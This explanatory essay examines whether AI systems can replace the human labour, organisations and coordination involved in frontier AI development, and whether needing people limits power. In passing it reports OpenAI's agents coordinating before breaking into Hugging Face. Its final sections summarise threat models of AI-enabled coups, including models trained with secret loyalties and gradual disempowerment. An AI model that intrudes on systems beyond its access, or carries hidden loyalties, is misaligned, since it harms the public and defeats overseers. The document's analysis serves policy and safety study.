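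In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's proposal partly on these grounds. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think the industry should regulate itself, and would give companies like Anthropic less power over the pace of development. That is compatible with slowing down, as long as elected governments decide how.

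The danger to competition depends on what the companies agree to. Companies that share accident reports can still build whatever they like. Agreeing on minimum tests also leaves each company free to do more, provided nobody punishes it for being more careful than the rest. Limiting the speed of development restricts what customers can buy and is the easiest kind of agreement to abuse, so the case for public supervision is strongest there. It is also the measure developers are least able to adopt alone.

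## Whether AI systems can replace the human effort

AI developers now hand a growing share of their research to AI systems. If those systems could do all of it, building a frontier model might no longer take many people.

The idea that AI systems can replace the human effort combines three separate claims: that developers will need fewer researchers, that building a model will need fewer organisations, and that people will no longer have to coordinate with each other to build one. Evidence that AI can do researchers' work doesn't show that a developer can manage without suppliers, because a company could lay off nine tenths of its researchers and still buy every chip from Nvidia.

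### How much of the research AI systems do

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

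The 26% is a share of work rather than jobs. Suppose a team used to do 100 tasks a month and now does 200, with Claude leading 52 of them. People still lead the other 148, more than the 100 tasks the team did before.

Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A model that overrates AI's contribution would presumably have inflated February's figure too, so the increase since February is more convincing than the 26% figure itself.

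The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked less in total than humans. But an hour of agent work doesn't equal a fixed amount of human work, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats the ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

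The agents also needed help from people, who intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

OpenAI's researchers now post less often in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for such questions, and one team stopped holding them. Agents are therefore replacing some of the contact between colleagues, as well as some of the coding.

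The most recent evidence comes from outside the companies, though they helped with it. METR studied Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. The true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, and did not think faster growth in computing power explained it. Anthropic's researchers were still using the models mainly as assistants.

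Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the bulk of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR warned that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

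Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work deserve little weight. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

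### Engineering without judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work with no simple score. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

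The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Nine of the researchers' 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would instead get stuck in a loop of errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half their model credit unspent. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways.

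Two papers make a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Developers have also released stronger models since. More fundamentally, Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most of that development consists of steadily improving a score, agents with poor judgement could still take over much of it.

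### When each gain pays for the next

If AI helps build better AI, the better AI might help even more. Experts disagree about where this leads. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, describes scenarios in which progress accelerates dramatically and creates extreme risks. Some people instead see AI's use in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort, which produces better algorithms. New ideas also get harder to find, so each gain has to add enough effort to make up for that. With their estimates, the condition is

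r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research, which is about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been growing roughly threefold a year. The 6.5 is the number of points models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, when algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.7 times. The value of u, the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point, is unknown. The condition holds if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

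A 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15%, those 0.065 points raise it by 1%. In the model, that is just enough to keep algorithms improving at the same rate.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate u from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI's help was hard to detect. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

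A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research. At 9% a point, each gain leads to a further gain slightly more than half as large. By a simple calculation from the model, progress would then be more than twice as fast as it would be with growth in people and chips alone. This is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, although two such rough figures could agree by coincidence.

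The 9% is also an average, and recent points may be worth more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, so much of the outside evidence on automated research comes from one small organisation.

### Whether chips limit the gains

The main dispute is about what happens if AI labour grows much faster than the supply of chips. Researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments, which take a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs.

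Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten while the computing power for experiments stays the same. If the scarcer of the two limits output, as in a weakest-link problem, the extra labour adds nothing. If output is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power, it rises about 3.2-fold. If AI labour could do the work without experiments, output might rise nearly tenfold. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can substitute for computing power in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive.

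A better researcher might learn more from each experiment by choosing experiments well. The agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues instead rejected ideas on inconclusive evidence. Improving the agents' judgement would therefore do more to relieve a shortage of chips than adding many more of them.

Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized training and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If that pattern is inherent to the technology, better algorithms will help little without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different algorithms.

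OpenAI's experience in August suggests that its researchers have plenty of uses for chips. When new security rules restricted work on its most capable model, the computing power used for one type of training on that model fell by 59% in a week. Researchers shifted to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline. OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as other obstacles disappear.

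METR's finding that computing power doesn't explain Anthropic's speed-up is some evidence against computing power tightly limiting what AI labour can achieve. But Anthropic has kept receiving new chips, so the finding doesn't show how far AI labour could go without them.

People can also slow down the work. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If a project's time is split evenly between writing code and reviewing it, making the writing ten times faster only cuts the total to 55% of the original time, and making it instant cuts it to 50%. A company could have AI do the reviewing as well, but it would then have to trust AI to judge AI's work.

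### The inputs that still depend on other people

AI can most easily replace human labour where the product is digital and a computer can check it, which includes much of the work of coding, running experiments and fixing faults. AI can also do some of the work of producing data, by writing training examples and helping to build the exercises used in reinforcement learning. The web pages used for pretraining already exist. These tasks don't need many new people unless a model has to learn something that only specialists know.

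AI can help design chips, but TSMC still has to manufacture them on ASML's machines. Robots could eventually do more of that work. Until then, even an AI developer with no human researchers would depend on its suppliers' staff.

Data centres also need land and electricity, and people nearby may object. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The residents had no part in AI research, and better code would not have resolved their objections.

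Frontier developers need money from people who can refuse to provide it. Investors fund much of these companies' spending because revenue doesn't cover it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and makes AI more capable. This could free a developer from its investors, but it would then rely on its customers and still have to buy the chips from someone.

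Legal permission is the hardest input for AI labour to replace. A government can forbid a training run or ask for a release to be delayed, as the US government did with GPT-5.6's public release. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation, investor sentiment, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons AI's growth could depart from its present trend.

The evidence therefore supports fairly well the claim that a given amount of research will take fewer people. In one of the futures that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Frontier developers haven't shrunk so far. Their staff doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, though most of that growth came before agents could do much research. A developer that wants to stay ahead may use AI to do more research instead of employing fewer people.

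There is much less evidence that AI development will need fewer organisations. Cheap research labour from AI could help small companies catch up, or it could turn a small lead into a large one if the leading company has the best AI systems for research and doesn't share them. Developers would still need suppliers in either case. The claim that people won't have to coordinate at all has the least support, since buying chips, raising money and getting permission all involve coordination.

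Automation changes the safety argument less than it might seem to. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, but rival developers would still have to adopt its findings. It also isn't obvious that automated research will favour safety over capability. According to Mint, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work.

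### One person directing a thousand AI agents

Suppose one person, with no other staff, directs a thousand AI agents to build a small model. Collective action requires two or more agents, so whether this counts depends on what "agent" means. AI companies use the word for software that carries out a task over many steps. Philosophers usually reserve it for something that acts for reasons, or at least pursues goals and tries another approach when one fails.

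Under de Neufville and Baum's outcome-based definition, the person and the AI systems take part in collective action if the systems count as agents, because their actions combine to produce the model. If the systems are only tools, the person is using equipment, as a farmer uses a combine harvester. The model is then a product of collective action only because other people made the chips, ran the power station and wrote the training data.

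The intention-based accounts differ more. Searle denied that running a program could by itself give a machine intentions, so on his view the agents can't share any. The person could still have a "we-intention" by mistake, like the man who thinks a stranger is helping him push his car.

Bratman explains intentions by their role in planning, so his account could more easily include machines. A system that keeps to a plan and adjusts it when it clashes with someone else's might qualify. But an agent whose only job is to repair one file needn't have any plan for the whole model. Gilbert's account is harder for AI to satisfy, because it requires participants to owe each other something. Most people would think that someone who shuts down the agents halfway through has wasted money but hasn't broken a commitment to them.

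Salomone-Sehr's account includes the agents most easily, because they follow a plan that explains why their activities fit together. The only open question is whether what they do counts as action.

It isn't clear whether a thousand copies of one model count as one participant or many. They have the same parameters, but they may have different instructions and different records of what they've done. They can also coordinate, as OpenAI's agents did when they exchanged messages before breaking into Hugging Face. Agents can do this whether or not they have intentions.

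If AI systems count as agents, automation can't end collective action in AI development, because it only changes who takes part. Building advanced AI would still require collective action even if one person could do it without help from other people. Estimates of how many people must agree before a powerful model can exist should therefore count only humans.

### Needing people as a limit on power

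When work needs many people, each of them has some chance to refuse. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. According to Reis, a shared culture and a shortage of AI talent have given researchers and engineers bargaining power. If AI could do their jobs, they would lose much of that power.

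The case also shows that such a refusal can have a limited effect, because other companies took over the work. To stop a project altogether, everyone who could do the work has to refuse. Reis also points to signs that employees have resisted military work less in recent years.

The same reasoning applies to governments. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed others, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A leader whose drones and officials were AI systems would not face the risk of such a refusal.

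Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to one person. Someone with access to training could give the systems a secret loyalty that later users don't detect. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. None of these requires AI to do everything people do, only enough that people couldn't stop the plan by refusing to help.

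A smaller group can also keep a secret more easily. Suppose each person in a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. With 1,000 people, exposure is almost certain. With 100 the chance is about 63%, and with ten it is about 10%. Replacing the missing people with copies of one AI model doesn't bring the chance of exposure back up, because if one copy goes along with the plan, the others probably will too.

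Needing people's help has never been a reliable safeguard, though. Many dictators have found plenty of people to help them out of belief, fear or ambition. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training models to refuse to take part in a coup, auditing them for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities more widely. A well-trained model might refuse more consistently than frightened soldiers would, but this protects people only if nobody can secretly retrain it.

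Suppliers would be a weak check on a sudden seizure of power. They can refuse to deliver next year's chips, but a data centre that already has its chips needs only electricity and some maintenance. Depending on other people limits someone who is slowly building up power much more than someone who is using power they already have.

The recommendation to share capabilities is also hard to reconcile with the case for restricting dangerous models. Limiting access to a model that can help make biological weapons reduces the risk of misuse, but it gives the people who still have access an advantage over everyone else.

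*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, companies and governments will have less reason to look after people, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. A company that kept its human staff to prevent this would lose business to competitors that didn't, so people could collectively bring about a result that none of them wanted.

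Pensioners are a possible counterexample. They do little paid work, but in many democracies they have a great deal of political influence because they vote. If people could keep their votes and own a share of what AI produces, they might keep their influence without their jobs. The comparison is limited because pensioners live alongside working people who expect to retire one day. A government whose income, police and army no longer depended on people would have less to fear from ignoring an election.

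The argument also requires AI to replace people across most of the economy, while the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could not write an acceptable research paper. But if a society waits until the replacement is nearly complete, people may already have lost the means to resist it.

Laws can require several people to cooperate on a task that one person could do alone. The US military, for example, requires two officers to launch a land-based nuclear missile. Governments could make a similar rule for starting the largest training runs or changing what a military AI system will refuse to do. The rule would protect people only as long as somebody could still enforce it against those in charge.
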